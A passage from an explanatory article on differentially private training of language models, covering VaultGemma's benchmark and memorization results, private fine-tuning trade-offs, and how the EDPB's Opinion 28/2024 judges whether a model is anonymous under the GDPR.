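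A hospital could make the patient the unit of privacy and limit the combined influence of each patient's records. It would need to know which records belong to each patient, and it would usually have to add more noise for the same ε.

### What it costs

VaultGemma has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it with differential privacy from the start. The table compares its percentage scores with those of a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy and those of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights.

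| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers describe VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, as roughly five years behind models trained without it. Some of its gap with Gemma 3 may have other causes, since Gemma 3 also used a newer training method. But VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization. When the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text.

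The large drop on trivia is expected because differential privacy can't distinguish a patient's diagnosis from a useful fact that appears in one document, so it limits what the model learns from either. Ramesh and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim. About 40% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39%, although the real articles appeared after its release. As well as leaving out facts they had failed to learn, the private models made up false ones, possibly because noisy training spreads probability over more of the wrong words.

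Fine-tuning with differential privacy takes less computation. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, it left the model's existing knowledge largely intact, but the model learned less from the new data. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 articles, including some on recent AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about these AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. At ε = 8, the model showed no measurable gain on these topics, and the formal guarantee still put almost no limit on attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Larger datasets should allow a better trade-off between privacy and learning. Private fine-tuning does not protect people whose data the original model had already memorized.

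Image generators have been harder to train with DP-SGD. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tried it on their CIFAR-10 diffusion models, and training failed every time, even with an ε of about 50. Either clipping or noise alone made it fail. They noted that others had succeeded with small diffusion models.

### When does a regulator consider a model anonymous?

A developer in Europe also has a legal reason to reduce these risks. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to show that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, how to judge such claims. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous because it contains weights instead of records,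 so regulators have to decide case by case.

Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident, must also be insignificant for every person. The opinion gives no numerical threshold. Because the test applies to every person, a model with a low average risk still fails if a few unusual records are exposed.

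Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use. A developer that keeps a model internal still has to consider leaks and unintended uses. The EDPB points out that filters on a model's outputs may not stop someone with direct access from extracting data.

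The opinion lists other evidence regulators can consider, including steps to reduce overfitting, the ratio of training data to model weights and, "crucially", the use of techniques such as differential privacy. None of these is decisive by itself. Developers can also submit the results of membership inference and extraction tests, but passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. If the documentation doesn't show that the measures were effective, a regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance with the GDPR.
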